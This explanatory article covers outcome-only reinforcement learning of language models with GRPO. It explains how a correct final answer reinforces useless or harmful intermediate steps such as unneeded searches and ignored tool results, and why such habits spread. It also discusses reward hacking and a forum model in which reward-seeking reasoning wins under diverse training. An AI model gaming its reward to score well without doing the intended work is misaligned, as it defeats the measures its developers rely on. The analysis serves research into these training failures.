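# Reward hacking and spurious intermediate steps when language models are trained on outcome rewards alone

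## What is outcome-only reinforcement learning, and when is a step spurious?

In outcome-only reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores only the final answer of each attempt, and training makes the attempts with good answers more likely. Developers use it mostly for tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, programming, and questions with short factual answers. The steps before the answer are not scored, so a successful attempt can contain steps that contributed nothing to the answer.

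Suppose someone asks an agent (a language model that can call tools) how long a river is. The agent queries a search engine, ignores the passages it returns, and answers from memory, using what earlier training stored in its parameters. Because the answer is correct, the attempt receives the full reward. Training then makes the whole attempt more likely, including the search.

Real agents come close to this. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to answer questions with a search engine, rewarding only the final answer. By the fiftieth training step, nearly every attempt included a search. On seven test sets, the trained models searched on every question they could have answered from memory. This shows that those searches were unnecessary, but not that the models ignored the results.

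### The training loop

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability, and reinforcement learning calls this rule the policy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything written so far, an action as the next token, and a trajectory as the prompt with the complete response. An agent's trajectory also contains its tool calls and their results, and it can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing up credit, cites a software-engineering set-up in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Steps, such as a line of reasoning, a search or a crop of an image, are usually a more convenient unit than tokens.

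The verifier decides whether the final answer is correct. In its most common form, given in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), it returns 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's manual, also lists unit tests and the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or end state, whereas a process reward scores individual steps.

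*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known example, a reasoning model trained by the company DeepSeek-AI. For mathematics, the model had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule could check it. For programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for these tasks because of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the work the score is meant to measure. The training was not purely outcome-based, since a second reward of equal weight checked that the reasoning was between the right tags, though it did not check the content of the reasoning.

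Some outcome rewards also penalize effort. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), the control model's reward is the clinical value of its final decision minus a fixed penalty for each piece of information it requested. The penalty discourages excessive requests, but the reward still doesn't identify which request changed the decision and which was irrelevant.

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as an alternative that needs fewer computing resources than methods that train a second network to predict rewards. One round of GRPO training goes as follows.

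1. The training program draws a batch of questions and keeps a fixed copy of the current policy.
2. That copy writes a group of attempts at each question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, with 32 questions to an update.
3. The verifier scores every attempt.
4. The program turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group.
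5. It adjusts the model's parameters, making the tokens of attempts with positive advantages more likely and those of attempts with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can profitably push a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Then the next round begins.

For attempt i in a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage is

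Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the river question and gets six right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight were right, every reward would equal the mean, and the group would push the policy in neither direction.

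GRPO assigns an attempt's advantage to every token the policy wrote in that attempt. The agent's search query therefore gets +0.58, the same as the sentence containing the answer. The retrieved passages get nothing because the policy did not write them. In the derivation by Shen and colleagues, the terms for the environment drop out of the calculation. Search agents already train this way. *Search-E1* (2026) describes the influential Search-R1 system as placing search calls inside the trajectory and applying GRPO to the correctness of the final answer.

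### What a step is worth

Working out how much each step contributed to the outcome is called credit assignment. GRPO's advantage compares whole attempts and cannot settle it. The comparison has to start at the moment when the agent took the step:

U(h, a) = P(success | h, a) − P(success | h, a′)

Here h is the history (everything in the trajectory before the step), a is the step, a′ is a stated alternative, and U is the step's contextual utility. The same policy continues after either a or a′. A step is spurious if training reinforces it even though its contextual utility is zero or negative. A useless search in an attempt with a negative advantage is not spurious, because training makes it less likely.

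Zhang gives a more general version of the same comparison. It subtracts the expected reward with a declared reference step from the expected reward with the actual step. Both branches must start from a matched state and continue under the same protocol. Zhang warns that a different reference step, continuing policy or verifier defines a different quantity, so "the value of the search" means little unless all three are specified.

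Suppose the river agent recalls the right length 95 percent of the time and never reads its search results. Its chance of success is 95 percent with or without the search, so U is zero. For an agent that recalls the right length 30 percent of the time but gets it right 90 percent of the time after reading the results, U for the same query is +0.6.

The history matters partly because it includes the question, and how much a step helps depends on the question. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that searching generally improves accuracy on questions that have an answer but makes models worse at declining to answer those that have none. On hard research questions, a search can be almost indispensable. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions on which some agents found the key evidence and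 others did not. The agents that found it answered correctly 73.8 percent of the time, and the others 2.2 percent. Because this compares different agents rather than two branches of one attempt, part of the gap may reflect skill or prior knowledge, but the 2.2 percent rate suggests that agents could rarely answer from memory. The value of written reasoning also seems to depend on the question. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), researchers could often read a model's final answer from its internal activations early in its reasoning on easier questions, while on harder ones the answer formed as the reasoning went on.

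Whether a step is spurious also depends on earlier steps in the same attempt. Reading a file twice in a row is normally pointless, but rereading it after it has changed may be essential. For this reason, *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) does not treat repetition alone as a sign of redundancy.

One natural alternative to taking a step is to stop and answer immediately. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, 2026) measured the largest share of steps that could be cut from the end of a correct chain of reasoning so that the model, when forced to answer, was still right. This share was between 61 and 93 percent, depending on the model and the test set. Another alternative is the policy's average behavior at that point. *OpCredit* (2026) takes the return that followed the step and subtracts the average return over attempts that reached a matching context. Textbook reinforcement learning similarly defines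 the advantage of an action as its expected return minus the policy's average return from that state.

Under this second choice, if a policy always searches at a given point, its average there is the average of searching, so a typical search scores about zero whether it is vital or worthless. The models that Tang and colleagues trained on outcome rewards had almost stopped skipping searches, so finding out whether their searches were needed requires comparing them with not searching.

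A step's utility changes during training because the continuing policy changes. Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions their model could answer without searching rose from 12.7 percent at training step 100 to 24.3 percent at step 300. A search that was worth making at step 100 could therefore be spurious at step 300, even with the same question and query. Utility also differs between models. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) gave agents a way to verify whether an action had taken effect, which cut false final claims by 28 percentage points, pooled over 144 matched pairs. One GPT model showed no gain because it already reported its results cautiously enough to avoid these errors.

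### Four kinds of spurious step

Some steps are inert, meaning they add no information and change nothing that later steps rely on. *CodeTracer* (2026) had annotators review coding agents' attempts. Its examples of steps that contributed nothing to successful runs include rereading a file already inspected and reapplying an identical patch.

A step can also do real work but be redundant because the answer was already settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of the model's final answer after each reasoning step. It typically jumped sharply to a high, stable level well before the reasoning ended, and the remaining steps left it unchanged. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41 to 52 percent of reasoning tokens came after the first step at which a model's trial answer matched its eventual one. That measure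 probably overstates the waste a little, because a model may reach an answer, abandon it and return to it. A search agent may settle on its answer from memory before the first query, or from the evidence it has found before the last query.

Training can also reinforce harmful steps, which lower the chance of success, when an attempt succeeds despite them. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes searches that returned a wrong value when the model had remembered the right one, and searches that returned nothing, after which the model abandoned a correct answer as insufficiently supported. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports an experiment with deliberately corrupted tool output. One set of models answered 85 to 94 percent of questions correctly unaided, but adopted the corrupted output on 49 to 60 percent of the questions they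 had got right. Because the errors were planted, these rates do not measure how often ordinary searches mislead models. They show that a tool call can have strongly negative utility, and when a model resists the bad output and answers correctly, an outcome reward reinforces that call along with the rest of the attempt.

The case is less clear for coding agents. *CodeTracer* has a separate category for trial and error, such as a wrong patch that the agent later overwrites with the right one. Such a patch looks harmful but could have positive utility, because the error message it produced may have helped the agent find the fix.

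Finally, an agent may take a step whose result could have mattered and then ignore the result. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Tool Ignored" and studies it in models that run code while doing mathematics. In one example, a model had to find the squared smallest distance from the origin to a parabola. Its code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18 from its own reasoning. The pattern accounted for at least 15 percent of errors in every combination of four models and four datasets. Xu and colleagues defined it for wrong answers only, so their count would exclude the river agent, which also ignores a result but answers correctly from memory.

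The river search is arguably redundant too, since the agent knew the answer before it searched. Giving the agent search results with a false length for the river would test whether it was reading them. If its answer changes, it was reading the results even though it didn't need them; otherwise, it was ignoring them.

### Before and after

Suppose an agent's draft answers are right 90 percent of the time, a check catches every mistake, and the agent repairs four out of five of them. Checking raises the chance of success from 90 to 98 percent, so its contextual utility is +0.08. In nine runs out of ten, the check finds nothing and makes no difference to the outcome. It is still worth making in every run, because the agent cannot know beforehand whether its draft is right.

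A step's contextual utility is judged before the step is taken, averaging over everything it might turn up. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that if an agent will take the same action whatever a check reports, the check cannot lower its expected loss, and any resources the check uses make it a net loss. The paper credits Howard (1966) with the principle that information has value only if it can change the decision. The unlucky check had value beforehand because the agent would have acted on an error if it had found one. The river agent's search was worthless both beforehand and afterwards, because no result would have changed its answer.

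Methods differ in whether they judge a step using only what the agent knew at the time or also using what happened later. *LAMB* (2026) calls an action redundant only on the basis of information the agent had before it acted, and does not count exploring unknown places against the agent merely because a shorter route turned out to exist. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) instructs a judging model to mark a step as an error if later observations show that it led to a wrong state, even if it seemed reasonable at the time.

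The two standards can classify the same steps differently. *TrajEvolve* (2026) removes steps from a successful attempt one at a time, replays the remaining actions, and calls a step redundant if the task still succeeds. In its example, an agent in a simulated household has to put a clean knife on a side table. The knife was on the countertop, and the four early steps in which the agent visited two places and opened them can be removed, so they get no credit. If the agent opened those places because it did not yet know where the knife was, the steps would not be redundant under *LAMB*'s rule, and their contextual utility may well have been positive.

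Judging a step afterwards does not necessarily bias training. In the checking example, the check makes no difference in nine runs out of ten and an average difference of 0.8 in the tenth, so the mean is +0.08, the same as the check's expected value beforehand. Training becomes biased when a method penalises each zero as a fault, because the agent then learns to stop checking.

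## How does a correct final answer give credit to a step that did nothing?

GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so it does not evaluate individual steps. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the shared advantage follows from the form of the reward.

### One number for every token

The return at a token is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the attempt. An outcome reward pays nothing until the end, so if later rewards count in full, the return at every token of attempt i is the final reward rᵢ. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward, which is also the same at every position. The advantage at token t is therefore

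Aᵢ(t) = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) = Aᵢ for every t

Mishra and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, which makes no difference here because all the tokens share the same divisor.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, write out what this means for a tool call. Their agents answer questions about images by writing code, for example to crop or enlarge part of a picture. An attempt has three parts: the reasoning before the call, the code C, and the reasoning and answer after the result comes back. The gradient that falls on the code is

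Aᵢ × Σ ∇ log π(oₜ | x, o₍<t₎), summed over the tokens t in C

Here x is the prompt, oₜ is the token at position t, and o₍<t₎ is everything before it. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that token more likely. The code's output enters this expression only through Aᵢ. If the answer is right and some other attempts in the group are wrong, Aᵢ is positive, and the update makes the code more likely whether the crop showed the detail needed to answer or an empty corner.

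Every token in a tool call gets the same advantage. For the river agent, the first token of the call largely determines whether it searches, and the later tokens determine the query. Reinforcing a useless search therefore makes the agent more likely both to search and to use that query again.

Uniform credit also means that each attempt contributes a single direction to the training update, the one that makes the whole attempt more likely, multiplied by a single number. Mishra and colleagues measured these contributions while training a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and found that they lay along only about two independent directions, whether the group had two, four or eight attempts. They link this to uniform credit but did not train a comparison model whose credit varied within an attempt, so the measurement does not establish the cause.

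### Eight attempts at one question

Suppose the river agent recalls the right length 75 percent of the time, searches in half its attempts, and never reads the results, so its searches have zero contextual utility. In one group of eight attempts, the agent searches in four and gets all of them right, then gets two of the other four right without searching. The mean reward is 0.75. Before scaling, each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75.

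| | Right | Wrong | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 4 | 0 | 4 × 0.25 = +1.0 |
| Did not search | 2 | 2 | 2 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = −1.0 |

The attempts that searched have a total advantage of +1.0 and those that didn't have −1.0, although the searches contributed nothing. We can treat the choice as a single action with two options, each with its own logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that one GRPO step changes an option's logit by the total advantage of the attempts that took it, times the step size, divided by the number of attempts. With a step size of 1, the logit for searching rises by 1/8 and the logit for not searching falls by the same amount, which raises the probability of searching from 50 to about 56 percent.

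It is just as likely that two of the four attempts with a search succeed and all four without one succeed. The totals are then reversed, with −1.0 for searching and +1.0 for not searching. When a group splits four and four, the total for searching is half the difference between the number of successes with a search and the number without. These numbers are equal in about 32 percent of such groups, so the update favors neither option. It favors searching in about 34 percent of groups and not searching in the remaining 34 percent.

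### Why the pushes average zero

The cancellation does not depend on there being two options or eight attempts. Let h be the history at some point, π(a | h) the probability of action a there, and Q(h, a) the expected final reward if the agent takes a and then continues with the same policy. The average push at h weights each action's push by how often the policy takes it:

Σₐ π(a | h) Q(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h) = Σₐ Q(h, a) ∇π(a | h)

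The two sides are equal because ∇ log π is ∇π divided by π. If every action at h has the same expected reward c, then

Σₐ c ∇π(a | h) = c ∇ Σₐ π(a | h) = c ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so no change in the parameters can raise all of them at once. When every action has the same expected reward, the updates cancel on average.

The same algebra shows that subtracting a baseline does not bias the update if the baseline is the same for every action at that point. GRPO's group mean nearly meets this condition. It includes the attempt's own reward, which multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G but does not change its direction.

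This also answers a criticism by Mishra and colleagues. In a task with several turns, GRPO's baseline estimates the chance of success at the start of the attempt, not at the current turn, and they call this mismatch a bias. The mismatch depends only on the history, so it is the same for every action the agent could take next. It therefore cancels on average, making the updates noisier without favoring any action.

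Dividing by the standard deviation needs a separate argument, because the divisor depends on how the attempts turned out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the case in which every answer is either right or wrong. In a simplified setting, they prove that the average GRPO update is the true gradient of the success rate times a positive number, even though groups that are all right or all wrong contribute nothing to the update. So the average update is zero wherever the true gradient is zero.

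The positive number grows very large for questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right, and the noise can also be large for those questions. If seven of eight attempts succeed, each success has a scaled advantage of +0.38 and the failure has one of −2.65. If the failure happens to be the only attempt without a search, the whole penalty goes to not searching.

### Uniform credit can tell useful steps from useless ones, slowly

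For a step that the agent either takes or skips, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PORTool*, derive the average push on the logit for taking it:

p(1 − p)(B − C)

Here p is the probability of taking the step, B is the average credit of attempts that take it, and C is the average credit of attempts that skip it. The policy randomly samples both sets of attempts from the same history, so on average they differ only in the step and what follows from it. If every attempt has equal weight, B − C is the step's contextual utility before scaling. On average, useful steps therefore become more likely, harmful steps become less likely, and useless steps remain equally likely, even though the verifier doesn't check individual steps.

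The factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent searches, limits how fast training can change that probability. If searching raises the chance of success by 0.6, the average push toward searching is 0.15 when the agent searches half the time, but only about 0.006 when it searches 99 percent of the time. The push against a harmful search would be just as weak once nearly every attempt included it, because there would be few attempts without it for comparison.

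Noise also makes it hard to tell whether a step helped. Suppose a search raises the chance of success from 75 to 85 percent, and every group has four attempts with the search and four without. The total advantage for searching averages +0.2 per group, but its standard deviation is about 0.56, so luck can easily outweigh the search's real effect when there are few groups. It takes about 32 groups, or some 250 attempts from the same situation, for the average to be two standard errors above zero. If the search adds only one percentage point, it takes about 3,700 groups.

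A lucky training run can raise a model's accuracy even when rewards are random. If a coin toss decides whether an answer counts as correct, every token has the same expected reward, so no token merits the update it gets. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained one version of the OLMo-2 language model this way. The prompts kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem but had random tokens in place of the problem. The model started at 20.5 percent accuracy on held-out problems, and the best of 32 runs finished at 68.5 percent. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent in every recorded evaluation. Mao and colleagues conclude that some random updates bring out abilities the model already had, provided the prompt elicits them.

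The 68.5 percent comes from the luckiest run, and the experiment measured accuracy, not unnecessary steps. It does show that the effect of uninformative pushes need not stay small over 500 training steps. In another of their experiments, one model also gained an average of 13.7 percentage points. This does not contradict the proof, which concerns a single update to the policy's probabilities. That model started at 13.5 percent accuracy, so it had far more room to rise than to fall, and it trained on a fixed store of attempts instead of fresh ones.

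### What the proof assumes

The zero average is a result about an idealized version of GRPO:

- The attempts come from the policy that the update is about to change. In practice, a program often makes several updates from one batch. Wu and colleagues used batches of 512 and updated on 128 samples at a time, so the later updates used attempts from a slightly older policy.
- Nothing clips the update or penalizes drift from a reference model. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a fresh batch, when the old and new probabilities are still equal, but it can matter on later ones. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both study it under random rewards, where the correctness of the answers cannot explain a systematic drift.
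- Each situation has its own parameters. The sum at a given history is zero even without this condition, but in a real model the same parameters serve many situations, and learning to search where it helps can also raise the rate of searching where it does not.
- Every attempt carries equal weight, whatever its length.

The proof also requires all the actions at a point to be equally good, not only the two being compared. Suppose the river agent can search, answer directly or give up, and giving up always fails. The average update then makes giving up less likely and raises the logits of the other two actions, with a larger increase for the more common one. An agent that mostly searches would search even more often, though searching is no better than answering directly.

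Within these limits, uniform credit is noisy but not biased towards useless steps. Chance can reinforce a spurious step in a single group, but the effect averages out to zero over many groups.

### Good steps in failed attempts

The same rule also causes the opposite error. *EP-GRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO penalizes the correct tokens in a failed attempt as heavily as the wrong ones. When six of eight attempts succeed, the penalty for a good step in a failed attempt is three times as large as the credit for it in a successful one.

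Feng and colleagues describe a case of this in their image agents. An agent reasons its way to the correct answer, then crops the image, and the crop misleads it into changing the answer. The attempt fails, so GRPO makes the correct reasoning less likely along with the crop. Their method avoids penalizing the earlier reasoning. A sensible step can also fail for reasons outside the agent's control, such as when the search engine returns an error for the right query.

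Mathematical proofs make such steps easier to identify. Lean is a program that checks formal proofs, which are written as sequences of commands called tactics. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) notes that Lean can accept many tactics in a proof that fails as a whole. Training on the outcome alone penalizes them all. But Lean accepts any valid tactic, even one that doesn't bring the proof closer to completion, so an accepted tactic that leads to a dead end may deserve the penalty.

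Kim and Yun added a score for each tactic, penalizing valid tactics before the first error by 0.05 and everything from the error onwards by 0.1. With 64 tries per problem, one of their models solved 59.2 percent of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, compared with 57.9 percent after outcome-only training. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, both versions solved 19.0 percent.

Penalizing valid tactics less than faulty ones explains little of that gain. When Kim and Yun gave both the same penalty, the model still solved 58.7 percent of MiniF2F, though its score on ProofNet fell to 18.1 percent. Even the full method penalizes valid tactics in a failed proof, only slightly less than faulty ones.

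The punishment of good steps largely evens out over many attempts, as does the reinforcement of useless ones. Suppose six of eight attempts take a useful step and five of them succeed, while one of the two that skip it succeeds. Before scaling, the attempt that takes the step and fails contributes −0.75 to the step's reinforcement, and the five that succeed contribute +1.25, for a total of +0.5. If all eight attempts take the same step from the same history, their contributions cancel exactly, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. The group then provides no training signal about that step, even if no attempt could have succeeded without it.

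Unequal weights can make the error systematic. The usual form of GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt, so a token in a short attempt gets more weight than one in a long attempt. Wu and colleagues prove that this can make the average update reduce the probability of a step even when no attempt can succeed without it. Suppose the agent takes such a step in 90 percent of attempts and succeeds in 30 percent of those. Successful attempts are 2,000 tokens long, failed attempts with the step are 400, and attempts without it are 1,000. These numbers satisfy the theorem's condition. The short failures outweigh the long successes, and the agent gradually unlearns a step it needs. If every attempt had the same weight, the condition would reduce to 1 < 0 and could never hold.

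## Why do useless steps spread if they earn nothing on average?

How often a model takes a useless step can change during training even if the average update is zero. Tang and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, and within fifty training steps their agents searched in nearly every attempt. Chance alone can change how often a step appears, and so can anything that breaks the assumptions behind the zero average, such as parameters shared across situations, weights that depend on length, and clipping. Some of these effects follow from algebra, others have been observed in real training runs, and a few are still conjectures.

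### Drift

Suppose one number controls whether the river agent searches: the log-odds L = log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability of searching. Each attempt succeeds with probability p whether or not it includes a search. Let xᵢ be 1 if attempt i includes a search and 0 if it doesn't. With a step size of 1 and no division by the standard deviation, a group of G attempts changes the log-odds by

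ΔL = (1/G) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) xᵢ

where r̄ is the group's mean reward. For any given set of rewards, the average of this sum is zero, because the advantages add up to zero. Each xᵢ varies independently with variance q(1 − q), so the sum has variance q(1 − q) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)². The expected value of Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² is (G − 1)p(1 − p). Putting these together gives

Var(ΔL) = (G − 1)/G² × p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)

With eight attempts, a 75 percent success rate and searches in half the attempts, the variance is about 0.005, so a typical update moves the log-odds of searching up or down by 0.07. After 100 such updates, the log-odds have typically moved by about 0.7, enough to take the search rate from 50 percent to 67 or 33 percent. A policy with a separate logit for each option moves twice as far, because one logit rises as the other falls. Larger batches slow this drift. If every update averages over 32 questions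 with 16 attempts each, as in DeepSeek-R1, the log-odds of a habit common to all the questions move about an eighth as far per update.

Drift also slows as q approaches 0 or 1. At a search rate of 99 percent, the typical change in log-odds is a fifth as large as at 50 percent, and the change in the search rate is less than a hundredth as large. A habit that drifts close to 0 or 1 by chance therefore tends to stay there for a long time.

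Drift stops when every attempt succeeds, because p(1 − p) is then zero. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, delays this. The variance becomes q(1 − q)/G times the probability that the group contains both successes and failures. For groups of eight with a 99 percent success rate, that is about nine times the variance without the division. But a group with no failures still changes nothing, and some developers leave such groups out. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a 501-billion-parameter model, says that the training program discards groups whose rewards are all the same. Once the river agent always gets the length right, its search rate on that question stops changing unless training on other questions moves it.

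The variance formula is proved for a simplified policy. Mao and colleagues' experiment with random rewards, in which the best of 32 runs gained 48 percentage points, suggests that accumulated noise can matter in real models too. But drift would move about as many agents away from searching as toward it, so it poorly explains agents that reach near-universal searching within fifty steps.

### Spill-over between questions

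Training can push an agent to search when searching is useless, because searching helps on other questions. Suppose the agent does not know the answer to 30 percent of its questions, and searching raises its chance of success on those from 20 to 80 percent. On the rest, it succeeds 90 percent of the time with or without a search.

| | Unknown (30%) | Known (70%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
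| Success without a search | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Success with a search | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Gain from searching | +0.60 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Gain after a cost of 0.05 per call | +0.55 | −0.05 | +0.13 |

If the policy has a single search rate q for all questions, the average push on the log-odds of searching is q(1 − q) × 0.18. This is positive at every search rate, so the agent moves toward always searching, even though 70 percent of its searches would then be useless.

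A policy that can tell known questions from unknown ones may still search unnecessarily. On known questions, the average training update to the search rate is zero, so the rate stays roughly the same. If the agent already searched on 80 percent of the questions it knew, it would continue to search on about 80 percent of them.

A penalty of 0.05 per search call discourages useless searches, but only in a policy that treats known and unknown questions differently. Such a policy learns to search only on unknown questions and earns an average reward of 0.855. A policy with a single search rate for all questions still gains 0.13 on average from searching, so it always searches and earns 0.82. It would stop only if the penalty exceeded 0.18, but then it would also stop searching on unknown questions, and its success rate would fall from 87 to 69 percent.

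What the agent learns first also matters. The penalty for searching discourages the agent from searching when it already knows the answer, but this effect is only about one twenty-fifth as strong if the agent has first learned to search on 99 percent of all questions as it is at 50 percent.

Models can learn to tell questions they know the answer to from ones they don't when making that distinction earns more reward. Reflection AI trained Beam on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Confident errors became rarer, while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed about the same. The model rarely declined at first, so the developers added examples of declining before reinforcement learning began. Deciding when to search also depends on this distinction.

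Reflection AI also observed spill-over directly. Some of Beam's training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information. After this training, the model began asking unnecessary follow-up questions in other conversations, which the developers had not intended. Penalties for unnecessary follow-ups and for asking instead of answering made the behavior less common. The report gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

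A habit that applies everywhere may have a further advantage when training is diverse. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, presents a toy mathematical model in which reasoning about how to get reward, which can help in any environment, competes with behaviors that earn reward without such reasoning. In the model, if training is diverse enough, reasoning about reward wins even when it starts out very rare. A reader's comment on the post points out that this depends on updates transferring between environments. "Search first" is also a general habit, so diverse training might favor it over a rule that depends on the question, but this is a conjecture because the model does not cover searches.

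### Correlation with useful steps

Spill-over can also pass from one kind of step to another. Suppose an agent sometimes checks its arithmetic, which helps, and sometimes repeats a search, which doesn't. A shared parameter w affects both:

- logit of checking = w + a
- logit of repeating the search = w + b

Checking has positive utility, so training raises both w and a by equal amounts. Repeating the search has zero utility, so b stays the same on average. But the logit for repeating the search also includes w, so repeated searches become more common as w rises. If both steps start at 50 percent, repeated searches reach 73 percent by the time checking reaches 88 percent.

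Two steps can also become more common together without sharing any parameters, if an earlier step leads to both. Suppose an agent begins half of its attempts with a plan to be thorough. In those attempts, it checks its work, which raises its success rate from 60 to 90 percent, but it also repeats a search 80 percent of the time instead of 10. Training makes the plan more common. Once 90 percent of attempts begin with it, the share with a repeated search has risen from 45 to 73 percent, even though the agent is no more likely than before to repeat a search either with the plan or without it. Biologists call the equivalent in genetics hitchhiking, where a neutral gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

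The Price equation, also from biology, describes how selection changes the average of a trait. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) gives it as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[wΔz]/w̄

where z is the trait, w is now reproductive success, and the second term covers changes between parent and offspring. If agents' attempts reproduced in proportion to their rewards and copied themselves exactly, the second term would be zero. In the thorough agent's case, the first term would raise the share of attempts with a repeated search from 45 to 52 percent in one generation. A covariance is all that selection needs. The repeated search need not have caused any of the successes.

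A forum post by megasilverfist (2026), *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)*, describes an experiment that tested how far such links extend in real models. The researchers fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 behavioral tendencies and measured the effect on the others. They also invited people to predict the results. The best outside entry scored 0.36 or 0.28, depending on how the organizers treated its blank predictions. A score of zero means no information, and the highest possible score was 0.85. So some of the pattern was predictable, but most was not. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, so its results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

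*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the idea to high-level features inside a model that influence many outputs. One hypothesis it discusses is that training reinforces these features along with the outputs that earned reward. If so, rewarding thorough work could strengthen a general tendency to be thorough, even where it doesn't help. The post makes only a theoretical case for this.

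### Nothing charges for waste

Spill-over and correlation raise the rate of useless steps, and an outcome reward does nothing to lower it again. The agent gets the same reward for a correct answer after ten searches as after one. Useless steps lower the reward only if they mislead the agent or use up its allowed turns or text.

GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model pulls the rate of each useless step toward its rate in the reference model rather than toward zero. If the reference model searches unnecessarily on half its questions, the penalty helps preserve that rate.

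Steps can also persist after they stop being useful. Tang and colleagues' agent needed fewer searches as training went on, but an outcome reward does not discourage a search that no longer helps but does no harm. Written reasoning could persist in the same way after a model learns to reach the answer without it.

Models can learn to use fewer tokens when developers penalize long outputs. Reflection AI rewarded Beam for successful solutions and penalized output beyond a budget. On a set of software engineering tasks, the model first learned to solve the same problems with fewer tokens, then later used additional tokens to solve more problems. This suggests that some of the original output was unnecessary. The result is weaker evidence about what caused the waste, because Reflection AI does not describe a matching run without the penalty.

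### Length and clipping

The training algorithm itself can encourage useless steps and discourage necessary ones. GRPO can do both because it usually divides each attempt's contribution by its length. The effect on a useless step depends on how well the attempt is already going.

Take a point from which attempts score, on average, m above their group's mean. If the agent stops there, the finished attempt has n tokens. If it first writes a useless check, the attempt has n + k tokens and the same chance of success. The average credit per token is m/(n + k) with the check and m/n without it. The difference is

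−mk / (n(n + k))

When m is negative, this is positive, so the update favors the useless check. Suppose the group's success rate is 75 percent, but the agent has made a doubtful assumption that leaves it with a 35 percent chance, so m is −0.4. If the check lengthens the attempt from 1,000 tokens to 2,000, it halves the penalty on each token. The update then favors the check as strongly as if the check had raised the chance of success by 20 percentage points without adding length.

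When an attempt is going well, the same rule discourages padding. If padding is equally likely everywhere and one parameter controls it, the two effects cancel on average. But a policy that can distinguish promising attempts from failing ones will learn to write less when an attempt is promising and more when it is failing. Only tokens the policy writes count, so the effect is much smaller for a search with a short query and long results than for a long passage of reasoning.

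Clipping can favor steps that are already common. With the usual range of 20 percent, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability reaches 1.2 times its old value, and stops penalizing it once its probability falls to 0.8 times that value. A token at 90 percent would have to reach 108 percent to hit the upper limit, so clipping never stops its reinforcement, but it can stop the penalties if the probability falls to 72 percent. A token at 10 percent can hit either limit. Random pushes up and down that would cancel without clipping can therefore favor common tokens, though only after the first update from a batch.

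### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested what GRPO does when the reward carries no information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. Rewarding only answers that matched a particular wrong answer raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the required box raised it by 13.8 points.

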